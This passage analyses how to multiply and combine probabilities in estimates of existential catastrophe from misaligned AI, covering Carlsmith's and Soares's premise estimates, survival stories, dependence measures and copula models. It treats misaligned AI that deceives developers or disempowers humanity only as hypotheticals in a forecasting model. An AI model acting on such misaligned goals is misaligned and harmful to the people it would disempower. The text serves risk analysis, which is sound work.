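Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the objection to Carlsmith. He argues that when people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answers drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two figures. Soares thinks that conditional probabilities should become extreme as an argument proceeds. If the first few stages that someone predicted come true, some underlying force is probably driving all the stages, and the remaining ones should be much more likely.

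His own estimate uses the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix:

| | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Alignment is much harder than building attractive misaligned systems, given feasibility | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause existential catastrophe, given both | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

The second row is close to a direct estimate of P(M given C), because it is conditional only on timelines. The joint probability of capability and misalignment is then 0.23 for Carlsmith and 0.81 for Soares. But the largest disagreement is in the third row, where Soares's figure is almost five times Carlsmith's, compared with less than three times in the second. Even if they agreed about how capability and misalignment are related, their catastrophe figures would still differ widely. Soares expects civilization to waste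 any warning it gets, and thinks few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage without also being capable of killing everyone.

Soares's and Carlsmith's numbers also allow a small test of whether extra stages lower the answer. When Soares quickly estimated all six premises, he got 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69% instead of 77%. He takes this as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy. Carlsmith's result fell slightly when he went from six premises to three, from 5.1% to 4.6% before rounding. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because Carlsmith had tried to keep the versions consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

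The reviewers' answers are a better reason to doubt that the number of stages determines the result, because they ranged from 0.00002% to 65% on the same six premises. A preference for moderate probabilities may have lowered some of these answers, but reviewers with strong views evidently felt free to express them.

Carlsmith accepts that people may under-update but rejects the conclusion that they should stop decomposing arguments. He replies to Soares that some claims really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. Compressing such a claim into one step would hide how unlikely it is. He thinks a good formulation divides an argument at its real uncertainties and makes any factor that affects several premises a separate premise.

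He suggests three such factors: a fast or concentrated take-off in AI capabilities, general civilizational incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general". It also seems to him, and this matters for the running example, that how easy alignment is in itself is largely uncorrelated with when advanced AI arrives. Any correlation would come mainly from what forecasters learn about whose worldview is correct. The causal arguments for and against this position belong in the discussion of common causes.

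Commenting on Carlsmith's post, Gregory Lewis says that better forecasters commonly split a question into stages and multiply the probabilities, although the longest chain he remembers using had four steps. He explains that people usually overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen, and that going through the steps corrects this. This experience comes largely from geopolitical questions that resolve within a few years. Forecasters get feedback on their conditional estimates for those questions, but not for premise 5.

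In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says multiplication is most likely to fail when people are competently trying to achieve something. Most of the uncertainty is then about how hard and how effectively they are trying, which affects every step. Estimating this common cause directly works better than estimating the steps. Premises 1 and 2 fit this description well, since companies are trying to build powerful AI. Premises 3 to 5 fit it less well, because they involve developers failing at something they would prefer to get right.

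### Stages to catastrophe or stages to survival

Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe is conjunctive. Every premise must be true, so one false premise is enough for survival. His appendix also includes "positive" versions, in which each step covers how humanity might avoid catastrophe, and these give a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares objects that this only rewords the same structure. Moderate uncertainty about each step still pushes the probability of survival towards 7/8 with three steps and 63/64 with six.

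Soares, by contrast, offers an argument in which humanity survives to 2070 only if three conditions all hold: it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. As an illustration, not his own estimate, he imagines a cautious person assigning these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

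No assumption about dependence can reconcile this example with Carlsmith's argument. If Soares's three figures are marginals, the probability of survival is at most 50%, so the probability of catastrophe is at least 50%. If all six of Carlsmith's figures are marginals, the probability of catastrophe through his premises is at most 40%. The two arguments differ in which conditions they treat as necessary. Carlsmith replies that survival does not strictly need all three of Soares's conditions, since there is some chance of surviving with less than 20 years or with a mediocre research culture. Soares can likewise answer that catastrophe does not strictly need all six of Carlsmith's premises.

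Lifland has a related objection to the framing, and compares the problem to a board game in which players aim for positions they can expect to win from. For AI, such a position would be a stable state in which no one will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to ask whether particular systems will cause a disaster, and Lifland thinks this makes them neglect how many developers there will be. If every developer has to be stopped, very high probabilities may be correct even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith agrees that the report could say more about the need for a stable state, but he thinks the probability of a good future overall is too broad a target, because it also depends on misuse of aligned AI and on risks unrelated to AI.

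Positive dependence does not always increase risk. Suppose 20 developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a system is 88%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 10%, the same as for a single developer. Positive dependence makes it more likely that several events all happen, but less likely that at least one of them does.

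In a commentary on work by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes using both arguments like Carlsmith's and "survival stories", the different ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues list four: a technical plateau, a cultural plateau in which society halts development, successful alignment, and effective oversight. They multiply the probabilities that each story fails, given that the previous ones have failed. According to Dung, an argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound because it may omit routes to catastrophe. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound because it may omit ways to survive, such as many misaligned AI systems holding one another in check. If the lower bound is higher than the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong.

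These bounds concern missing scenarios, whereas the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds concern unknown dependence. Dung's bounds hold only if the conditional probabilities are accurate. The multiple-stage fallacy also affects survival stories. A forecaster who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance of failing gets a 6% probability of catastrophe. If one story's failure makes the others more likely to fail, and the forecaster has not allowed for this, the true probability could be well above that supposed upper bound.

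### A newer estimate

Some recent factored estimates condition less carefully than Carlsmith's. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, works through eleven claims collected by the podcast host Liron Shapira, nearly all of them reasons why AI might not doom humanity. Some of his probabilities are conditional, such as a 20% chance that humans would stop a misaligned AI if one emerged. Others seem unconditional, such as a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness and a 50% chance that the most powerful AI will not try to conquer the universe. Robins does not say whether the 50% assumes that the claim about moral goodness is false.

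If it does not, the bounds apply to these two claims. Multiplying the probabilities that they are false, 70% and 50%, gives 35%. If their dependence is unknown, the probability that both are false could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. It is probably towards the high end, because an AI that became morally good through its intelligence would presumably not try to conquer anything. The two reasons for optimism largely overlap, so multiplying overstates their combined strength.

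Robins's flowchart gives a 30.63% chance of doom. He then reduces this to 2.76% by multiplying it by three discount factors: 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, 0.2 because superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) expect AI to go well, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments seem unworried. Multiplying by all three treats them as separate pieces of evidence, although superforecasters have surely noticed that past predictions of doom failed and have probably considered how developers behave.

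A year later, Robins called this adjustment "completely wrong". In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he raises the estimate from the claims themselves to 42.22%, partly because of rapid progress in AI agents and AI-driven mathematics. He drops two of the three discounts and averages his figure with the superforecasters' 0.88%, weighting theirs at 60%. Their number is for a different event, the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The old discounts would have reduced the new 42.22% to 3.8% instead of 17.42%, so the choice of method changes the answer by a factor of more than four. Unknown dependence between capability and misalignment can raise Carlsmith's figure by a factor of only about 1.5.

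## Measuring dependence between two yes-or-no events

A forecaster who wants a range narrower than the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds has to say how strong the dependence could be. For two yes-or-no events, one number is enough to describe the dependence, because p, q and x determine every cell of the two-by-two table.

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, note that a dependence measure for two events usually captures the whole relationship, since x can be recovered from the measure and the two marginals. By contrast, the correlation between two continuous quantities, such as height and weight, only summarises how they are related, and very different patterns can share the same correlation. *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017) proves that every table for two events with given marginals is a weighted mix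 of the two extreme tables, which have the smallest and largest possible x. With p = 0.65 and q = 0.40, the table for independent events is a mix of 40% of the table with x = 0.05 and 60% of the table with x = 0.40.

That weight could serve as the one number, but it is awkward because independence falls at a different weight for every pair of marginals. Each of the usual measures gives independence a fixed value. They all correspond to the same x, but the same dependence can look weak on one measure and strong on another. The calculations below with C and M are again illustrative.

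### Covariance and the phi coefficient

Covariance is the joint probability minus the product of the marginals, x − pq. It is 0.10 in the first section's positive-dependence table, where x = 0.36, and −0.16 in the negative-dependence table, where x = 0.10. Covariance is easy to calculate but hard to interpret without knowing its limits, which depend on p and q. In the running example, it can range from −0.21 to 0.14. If the marginals are 0.05 and 0.01, it cannot exceed 0.0095, however closely the events are related.

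The phi coefficient rescales the covariance:

phi = (x − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two variables, each equal to 1 when its event happens and 0 when it doesn't. So if someone says that capability and misalignment have "a correlation of 0.8", and means the events C and M, they are claiming that phi is 0.8.

In the running example that claim is impossible. The denominator is 0.234, so phi can only range from −0.21/0.234 = −0.90 to 0.14/0.234 = 0.60. A phi of 0.8 would require x = 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.234 = 0.447. Misalignment and dangerous capability would then occur together in 45% of futures, but misalignment occurs in only 40% of them. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) derives the general limits on phi from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

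Phi is even more misleading when both events are unlikely. For marginals of 0.05 and 0.01, it can range only from −0.023 to 0.44. A correlation of −0.02 cuts the joint probability to about an eighth of the product of the marginals, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 5.3 times the product, though both correlations look weak. In the running example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint probability only 9% above the product.

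According to Pohle and colleagues, phi measures how close two events are to being the same event. It equals 1 only if neither ever happens without the other, which requires their probabilities, p and q, to be equal. If capability (C) has probability 0.65 and misalignment (M) has probability 0.40, then capable, aligned systems have a probability of at least 0.25. This keeps phi well below 1 even if misalignment never occurs without capability. Phi is useful for judging a classifier, because its predictions should match the outcomes, but forecasters have no reason to expect C and M to coincide.

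Their main example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. The death rate was 12 times as high without vaccination, yet phi is only 0.23. Phi could not have exceeded 0.28 because so few patients died.

Pohle and colleagues recommend, among other measures, a little-known coefficient that the ecologist Cole proposed in 1949. It divides the covariance by the largest magnitude it could have with the same sign. For x = 0.36 the coefficient is 0.10/0.14 = 0.71, so x is 71% of the way from independence to the upper bound. A Cole coefficient of 0.8 is possible in the running example and gives x = 0.372. A speaker might also mean a correlation of 0.8 between two underlying quantities, such as how capable the systems are and how badly their goals diverge. Such a correlation is possible with any marginals, but converting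 it into a joint probability requires a further assumption, which copula models supply.

### Relative risk and the odds ratio

The relative risk of misalignment is P(M given C) divided by P(M given not C). For x = 0.36 it is 0.554/0.114, or about 4.8. This is probably the easiest measure to understand, but its value changes if one swaps the two events or compares probabilities of alignment instead of misalignment. Misalignment is 4.8 times as likely with dangerous capability as without it, while dangerous capability is only 1.9 times as likely with misalignment as without it. Alignment is about half as likely with dangerous capability as without it (45% versus 89%). All three statements describe the same table, but the first sounds much more alarming than the other two.

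The odds ratio avoids this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. The odds ratio r is the odds of M when C holds divided by the odds of M when C does not. In terms of the four cells,

r = x(1 − p − q + x) / ((p − x)(q − x))

The numerator of r multiplies the "capable and misaligned" cell by the "weak and aligned" cell, and the denominator multiplies the other two. Subtracting the second product from the first, instead of dividing, gives the covariance. For x = 0.36, r is 9.6. Swapping C and M leaves r unchanged, but replacing misalignment with alignment changes it to 1/9.6. r is 1 when the two events are independent, and it can take any positive value whatever the marginals are.

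The odds ratio also separates dependence from the marginals, an advantage that the statistician Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, considered especially important. He compared Leicester with two other sets of smallpox cases:

| Smallpox cases | Covariance | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 0.046 | 0.48 | 19.5 |
| Leicester | 0.027 | 0.23 | 13.5 |
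| Two London hospitals | 0.062 | 0.41 | 9.2 |

Leicester ranks last by covariance and phi but second by the odds ratio. The places differed in how many patients had been vaccinated and in how deadly the disease was, both of which affect covariance and phi. The odds ratios here are calculated from Yule's counts; he reported a rescaled version, (r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the odds ratio, which runs from −1 to 1.

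Yule also imagined a hospital that gives a new remedy to a growing share of its patients, while the death rate in each group, treated and untreated, stays constant. Although the remedy works equally well throughout, phi would start low, peak when about half the patients received it, and then fall, while the odds ratio would not change. Yule thought anyone told that the association had risen and fallen would be "legitimately puzzled".

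Suppose a forecaster thinks misalignment has a 55% chance with dangerous capability and an 11% chance without it. After a year of fast progress, they raise p, the probability of dangerous capability, from 0.65 to 0.95 but keep both conditional probabilities. Phi drops from 0.43 to 0.19, as if they now thought capability and misalignment were less closely related, while the odds ratio stays at 9.6.

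This invariance doesn't mean that the true odds ratio is the same for every p, since a forecaster who shortens their timelines may have good reason to change both conditional probabilities. Pohle and colleagues do not treat the invariance as decisive, because it comes with a drawback. The odds ratio does not rise in proportion to x, whereas Cole's coefficient does when dependence is positive. For C and M the odds ratio still seems the better choice, mainly because a forecaster can apply the same value to different marginals without producing impossible tables. Hino, Kato and Emura (2026) prefer it to phi for much the same reason in *A bivariate cure copula model with zero-inflated gamma frailty for right-censored data*, which models paired patients whose chances of cure vary.

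### From an odds ratio to a joint probability

Multiplying out the formula for r and collecting the powers of x gives a quadratic equation:

(r − 1)x² − [1 + (r − 1)(p + q)]x + rpq = 0

If r = 1, the first term disappears and x = pq. Otherwise, writing B for the expression in square brackets, the solution is

x = (B − √(B² − 4r(r − 1)pq)) / (2(r − 1))

The quadratic's second root, with a plus sign before the square root, is never a valid joint probability. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026), which solves the same equation for the probability that two tests both detect a disease, shows why. When r is above 1, the second root is larger than the average of p and q, so it exceeds the smaller of them, which is the upper bound on the joint probability. When r is between 0 and 1, the second root is negative.

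For r = 4 in the running example, the equation is 3x² − 4.15x + 1.04 = 0. Its roots are 0.329 and 1.055, and only the first can be a probability. Other odds ratios give the following results:

| Odds ratio | x | P(M given C) | P(M given not C) | x ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.142 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 1/4 | 0.185 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.329 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 1.26 |
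| 10 | 0.361 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.39 |

An odds ratio of 4 raises the joint probability x by only about a quarter, although it sounds like a strong relationship. It raises Carlsmith's product from 5.1% to 6.5%. Going from 4 to 10 adds another 0.032 to x, and even an odds ratio of 100 brings x only to 0.395. Negative dependence can change x more than positive dependence can. An odds ratio of 1/4 lowers x by 0.075, slightly more than an odds ratio of 4 raises it, and an odds ratio of 1/10 nearly halves it.

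The same odds ratios matter far more when both events are unlikely. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.01:

| Odds ratio | x | P(M given C) | x ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.00005 | 0.1% | 0.11 |
| 1/4 | 0.00013 | 0.3% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.00050 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0017 | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | 6.6% | 6.6 |

An odds ratio of 4 now multiplies the joint probability by 3.4, compared with 1.26 in the running example. C is rare here, so nearly all futures lack it, and P(M given not C) has to stay close to q. The odds of a rare event are also almost equal to its probability, so quadrupling the odds nearly quadruples P(M given C), and x along with it. In the running example, C covers 65% of futures, so raising P(M given C) requires lowering P(M given not C) to keep q at 0.40, and that fall accounts for most of the fourfold difference in odds.

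This is also why reading an odds ratio as a relative risk is nearly right for rare events but wrong for common ones. An odds ratio of 4 corresponds to a relative risk of 3.9 in the second table and 2.5 in the first.

The upper bound for the rare pair is 20 times the product, but ordinary odds ratios fall well short of it. Reaching even ten times the product takes an odds ratio of 21. Someone who multiplies two small probabilities could still be wrong by a factor of three or four because of a dependence that would barely matter to someone with larger ones. (Which odds ratios are plausible for C and M is a matter for sensitivity analysis.)

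### What the extreme cases require

At the upper bound of the running example, x = 0.40, misalignment has a 62% chance with dangerous capability and no chance without it, so the odds ratio is infinite. At the lower bound, x = 0.05, misalignment has an 8% chance with dangerous capability and is certain without it, so the odds ratio is zero.

Unless M is defined to be false whenever C is false, someone who believes the joint probability equals the upper bound has to think that weak systems never have goals that would matter, perhaps because they have no stable goals at all. But C has a threshold and a deadline, so it is also false in futures where developers fall just short of dangerous capability or reach it a few months late. The best systems in those futures would be nearly the same as systems that count as dangerously capable in other futures, and it is hard to see why the probability of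 misalignment should be zero for the first group and 62% for the second.

A slightly weaker version is much easier to believe. If misalignment has a 5% chance without dangerous capability, the joint probability x is 0.383, which is still close to the upper bound, and the odds ratio is 27 rather than infinite. A forecaster who thinks that dangerous goals mostly emerge together with the abilities needed to act on them could hold something like this view.

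The lower bound is harder to defend. If developers must learn to align their systems before they can reach dangerous capability, that could explain the 8%, but it would not explain why misalignment is certain in every future without dangerous capability. Progress might stall, or governments might halt it, while existing systems kept doing roughly what their developers intended. The lower bound gives such futures a probability of zero, though they seem quite ordinary. Letting 5% of the futures without dangerous capability contain aligned systems raises x only to 0.068, which still requires an odds ratio of about 1/160.

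The marginals also affect what the extremes require. For p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the upper bound means that only dangerously capable systems are ever misaligned, and they have a 20% chance of it. The lower bound means that dangerously capable systems are never misaligned, while weaker ones are misaligned about 1% of the time. That is still an extreme view, but it doesn't require believing that weaker systems are certain to be misaligned.

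If q is larger than p, dangerously capable AI is always misaligned at the upper bound. Soares comes close to this by giving the alignment premise a 95% probability conditional on feasibility. But a high conditional probability doesn't imply strong dependence. Someone who gives misalignment a 95% chance whether or not AI is dangerously capable treats the two events as independent.

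## Copula models of capability and misalignment

The two-by-two table divides possible futures at sharp lines, although capability and misalignment are both matters of degree.

A more detailed model scores each possible future on how capable the most advanced systems are by the stated date and on how far their goals diverge from what their developers intend. C happens when the capability score is above a threshold a, and M happens when the misalignment score is above a threshold b. The joint probability x is the chance that both scores are above their thresholds.

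The model uses only the order of these scores, so nobody needs to have measured them. But it does require the substantive assumption that any two futures can be ranked by how misaligned their systems are. For example, it is not obvious whether a system that misleads its developers slightly about everything is more or less misaligned than one that is honest about everything except a single plan.

### Sklar's theorem and the joint probability

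The rank of a capability or misalignment score is the fraction of futures with a score at or below it. A copula is the joint distribution of these ranks. Its value K(u, v) is the probability that capability has rank at most u and misalignment has rank at most v.

The mathematician Abe Sklar introduced the term in 1959, together with the result that now carries his name. Sklar's theorem states that for any joint distribution H with marginal distributions F and G there is a copula K such that

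H(a, b) = K(F(a), G(b))

Conversely, combining any copula with any two marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution. If both variables are continuous, the copula K is unique. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, points out that Sklar's original paper does not contain the theorem in this form. Textbooks assemble it from three separate theorems and play down the problems that arise when the variables are not continuous.

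The formula for x follows from one cell of the two-by-two table. C has probability p, so capability is at or below its threshold in a fraction 1 − p of futures. Misalignment is at or below its threshold in a fraction 1 − q. The probability that both are below is K(1 − p, 1 − q), and this is the "weak and aligned" cell, which also equals 1 − p − q + x. Therefore

x = p + q − 1 + K(1 − p, 1 − q)

Three copulas give results that are already familiar:

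- The independence copula is K(u, v) = uv. Here K(1 − p, 1 − q) = 1 − p − q + pq, so x = pq.
- The comonotonic copula is K(u, v) = min(u, v). It gives the upper Fréchet–Hoeffding bound, x = min(p, q).
- The countermonotonic copula is K(u, v) = max(0, u + v − 1). It gives the lower bound, x = max(0, p + q − 1).

Every other copula lies between the last two. In the running example, the upper bound looks less strange under the threshold model than in the table. Only the most capable systems pass the misalignment threshold, and systems just above the capability threshold are barely more misaligned than systems just below it. The bound still requires that capability alone determine misalignment.

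Some models of AI risk assume something close to this. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) treats a catastrophe as a random parameter crossing a critical value, after which the system's state jumps. The parameter might be computing power or how agentic the system is, and the state might be its degree of misalignment. If the parameter stands for capability and the state grows with it, capability and misalignment are comonotonic and x is at its upper bound. A forecaster who adopts such a model therefore fixes their dependence by choosing a single driving variable.

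### Kendall's tau and four families of copulas

Kendall's tau is a common way to compare how strongly copulas tie the two ranks together. For two futures drawn at random, tau is the probability that the one with the more capable systems also has the more misaligned ones, minus the probability that it has the less misaligned ones. It is 0 under independence, 1 for the comonotonic copula and −1 for the countermonotonic one. A tau of 1/3 means that the orderings by capability and by misalignment agree two thirds of the time.

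Four families of copulas are common in risk analysis, and each has one parameter that controls the strength of dependence (the Student t has a second).

The **Gaussian copula** is the dependence in a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ:

K(u, v) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v); ρ), with tau = (2/π) arcsin ρ

Φ⁻¹ converts a rank into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable, and Φ₂ is the joint distribution of two such variables.

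The **Student t copula** replaces the normal distribution with the heavier-tailed t distribution. Its second parameter, ν, is the number of degrees of freedom. The formula for tau is the same, and the copula approaches the Gaussian as ν grows.

The **Clayton copula** has an explicit formula with θ > 0:

K(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with tau = θ/(θ + 2)

The **Gumbel copula** has θ ≥ 1:

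K(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with tau = 1 − 1/θ

In these forms, the Clayton and Gumbel copulas allow only positive dependence, as *Efficient Bayesian estimation for flexible panel models for multivariate outcomes* (2017) notes, while the Gaussian allows positive or negative dependence. Someone who expects more capable systems to be better aligned would have to use the Gaussian or the t, or reverse one of the scores.

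The families differ most in how they treat extremes. *Boosting Distributional Copula Regression* (2022) defines upper tail dependence as the limit of the probability that one variable is above a given quantile when the other is above the same quantile, as that quantile approaches the top of the range. For C and M, it is the chance that a future among the most extreme for capability is also among the most extreme for misalignment. Lower tail dependence is the corresponding limit at the bottom of both ranges.

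*Design loads for wave impacts* (2025), a study of forces on ships and offshore structures, gives the tail dependence coefficients for four copulas. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, and the Student t has equal dependence in both tails. The Clayton has only lower tail dependence, with coefficient 2^(−1/θ), and the Gumbel has only upper tail dependence, with coefficient 2 − 2^(1/θ).

Convergence to the limit can be slow. The illustrative table below sets tau to 1/3 for three of the families, which gives θ = 1 for the Clayton, ρ = 0.5 for the Gaussian and θ = 1.5 for the Gumbel. Each entry is the probability that misalignment is in the top fraction of its distribution, given that capability is in the same top fraction of its own.

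| Top fraction | Independence | Clayton | Gaussian | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

The Gaussian copula has no upper tail dependence in the limit, but it still makes both variables 13 times as likely to fall in their top 1% together as they would be under independence. The Clayton copula only doubles that probability.

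These shapes correspond to different assumptions about AI. With a Clayton copula, weak systems are reliably harmless, but among highly capable systems, greater capability is only weakly associated with greater misalignment. This could happen if dangerous goals require a minimum of ability and further ability adds nothing. With a Gumbel copula, the association is strongest at high levels of both capability and misalignment, as it might be if a sudden jump in capability also broke alignment methods that had worked before. A forecaster who sets tau at 1/3 could find either assumption plausible.

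### Middling and rare probabilities

The next table applies the formula for x to two illustrative pairs of marginals. Every family has a tau of 1/3, and the Student t copula has four degrees of freedom.

| Copula | Upper tail dependence | x for p = 0.65, q = 0.40 | x for p = 0.05, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0.260 | 0.0005 |
| Clayton | 0 | 0.334 | 0.0010 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.332 | 0.0036 |
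| Student t | 0.25 | 0.329 | 0.0055 |
| Gumbel | 0.41 | 0.329 | 0.0072 |
| Upper bound | 1 | 0.400 | 0.0100 |

The Clayton entry for the rare pair can be checked by hand. With θ = 1, K(0.95, 0.99) = 1/(1/0.95 + 1/0.99 − 1) = 0.94097. Adding p + q − 1 = −0.94 gives 0.00097.

The choice of copula family hardly matters in the running example. The four values of x differ by at most 0.005, and Carlsmith's product is between 6.5% and 6.6% with any of them. For the rare pair, the Gumbel copula gives a joint probability more than seven times that of the Clayton copula, although both have the same marginals and the same tau. P(M given C) is 14% with the Gumbel and 1.9% with the Clayton.

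The gap also appears with the Clayton formula. *Using a priori knowledge to construct copulas* (2010) notes that applying this formula to the probabilities of exceeding a level, instead of the probabilities of staying below it, moves the tail dependence from the bottom of the range to the top. Koike uses copulas in this way for couples, where the chance that both partners outlive a given date is a copula of their separate chances. For C and M, the reversed formula with θ = 1 is x = 1/(1/p + 1/q − 1), which gives 0.329 for the running example and 0.0084 for the rare pair. For the rare pair, the two ways of applying the Clayton formula give values of x that differ by a factor of nearly nine.

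Someone who multiplies two small probabilities therefore has to say both how strong the dependence is overall and whether it persists at the extremes.

In a well-known mistake, banks before 2008 used the Gaussian copula to value securities backed by pools of loans. The safest slices of such a pool lose money only if many borrowers default together, so their value depends heavily on the joint tail. Losses on different assets become more strongly correlated in a downturn, which a Gaussian copula with a fixed correlation cannot represent. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann had warned in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (1999) that many common beliefs about correlation are false and come from naively assuming that what holds for the normal distribution and its close relatives also holds for other distributions.

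People disagree about how much of the 2008 crisis to blame on the formula. Some in the industry had tried to fix its weaknesses before the crisis, so ignorance of them cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the problem seems to have been that people kept using a simple model after they knew it was inadequate. Credit modellers also had years of data on defaults, and a forecaster of C and M has nothing comparable.

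### Why yes-or-no events cannot identify the copula

Even if there were data on C and M, they would not be enough to identify the copula. The formula for x uses the copula's value only at (1 − p, 1 − q), so the rest of the copula has no effect on the two-by-two table. Genest and Neslehova (2007) show in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data* that any copula with the right value at that point is a possible model for two yes-or-no variables.

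Suppose that p = 0.05, q = 0.01 and x = 0.0036. A Gaussian copula with a tau of 0.33 fits these numbers, as do a Clayton copula with a tau of about 0.80 and a Gumbel copula with a tau of about 0.13. An observer who recorded only whether C and M happened in each of a million futures could estimate x very precisely but still couldn't distinguish between these three copulas.

The observer could choose a copula family in advance and estimate its parameter. Genest and Neslehova confirm that the standard method, maximum likelihood, works for two yes-or-no variables. It finds the parameter value for which the copula matches the observed table. The match could easily mislead the observer, because every sufficiently flexible family will fit the table perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for any of them.

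The reverse problem is that tau says little about x. Genest and Neslehova derive limits on the values of tau that a given table allows. In terms of C and M, they are

4x(1 − p − q + x) − 1 ≤ tau ≤ 1 − 4(p − x)(q − x)

The two limits are always at least 1 apart, which is half of tau's range. They also show that, in the running example, a tau of 1/3 is compatible with any x from 0.098 to 0.40, so fixing tau raises the lower bound from 0.05 but leaves the upper bound unchanged. For the rare pair, the same tau allows any x from 0 to 0.01, which is the full Fréchet–Hoeffding range. The four families agree closely in the running example because they all spread the dependence fairly smoothly over the middle of the range, which a tau of 1/3 does not by itself require.

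Establishing that C and M are independent at one pair of thresholds does not justify assuming they are independent at another. Genest and Neslehova give the example of a copula that is an equal mix of the comonotonic and countermonotonic ones. Misalignment rises in step with capability in half of futures and falls as capability rises in the other half. If both events have a probability of 1/2, the mix gives x = 1/4, so the events are independent even though the underlying scores are not. Raising both thresholds until each event has a probability of 0.10 gives x = 0.05, five times the value under independence.

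Statisticians disagree about how damaging this is. Geenens argues that a copula separates dependence from the marginals only when the variables are continuous, that it is otherwise an arbitrary extension of the few points the data determine, and that copula methods then "miss entirely their own point". *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (2019) also rejects the common claim that analysts can keep using standard copula families for discrete data. By contrast, *Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors* (2023) holds that using a family still makes sense if the analyst knows its limitations, and *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) cites several authors who think the lack of uniqueness has no major practical consequences.

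That debate is mostly about count data, such as numbers of insurance claims, where the variables take many values and the data determine the copula at many points, rather than at just one as with two yes-or-no events. A forecaster who only wants x for one definition of C and one definition of M gains nothing from a copula, because an odds ratio can describe the dependence just as well without suggesting that anyone knows its shape.

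### When a copula still helps

A copula becomes useful when a forecaster cares about more than one pair of thresholds. "Capable enough to cause a catastrophe" is a vague phrase, and different readers will draw the line in different places. With q fixed at 0.40 and a tau of 1/3, moving the capability threshold has the following effect:

| Capability threshold | p | P(M given C), Clayton | P(M given C), Gumbel |
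|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

With positive dependence of this kind, a stricter definition of dangerous capability makes C less likely but makes misalignment more likely given C. People who set different thresholds should therefore use different figures for P(M given C), even if they agree about everything else. A copula keeps the estimates for different thresholds consistent, whereas separate guesses could easily imply a negative probability for some region between two thresholds.

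The copula that provides this consistency also determines how the answers change. The different copula families all give a joint probability of about 0.33 for the running example, which corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 4. For the rare pair, the same families give values from 0.0010 to 0.0072. Keeping the odds ratio at 4 gives 0.0017, but this is no more neutral than choosing a family, because it is also an assumption about how dependence behaves towards the extremes.

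Unlike moving a threshold, moving the deadline later can change the dependence as well as p, so the same copula need not apply to both 2030 and 2050.

The whole copula also matters when harm varies in severity. Suppose crossing both middling thresholds does one unit of harm and crossing both rare ones does 1,000 units. The expected harm is 1.3 units with the Clayton copula and 7.5 with the Gumbel. In both cases, most of the expected harm comes from crossing both rare thresholds, and we learn almost nothing about that part from knowing that x is about 0.33 at the middling thresholds. Anyone who thinks the worst AI catastrophes would be far worse than the typical one has to make some assumption about the joint tail, whether or not they write down a copula.

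Copulas are also convenient for testing how robust a conclusion is. Genest and Neslehova recommend them "without qualification" for generating alternatives in simulations and robustness studies, even with discrete variables. Running the same risk model with a Clayton and then a Gumbel copula quickly shows whether its result depends on the joint tail. But the range of joint probabilities from a few named families is not a bound. For the rare pair, that range leaves out possible values below 0.0010 and between 0.0072 and 0.01.

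### Proposals for AI risk models

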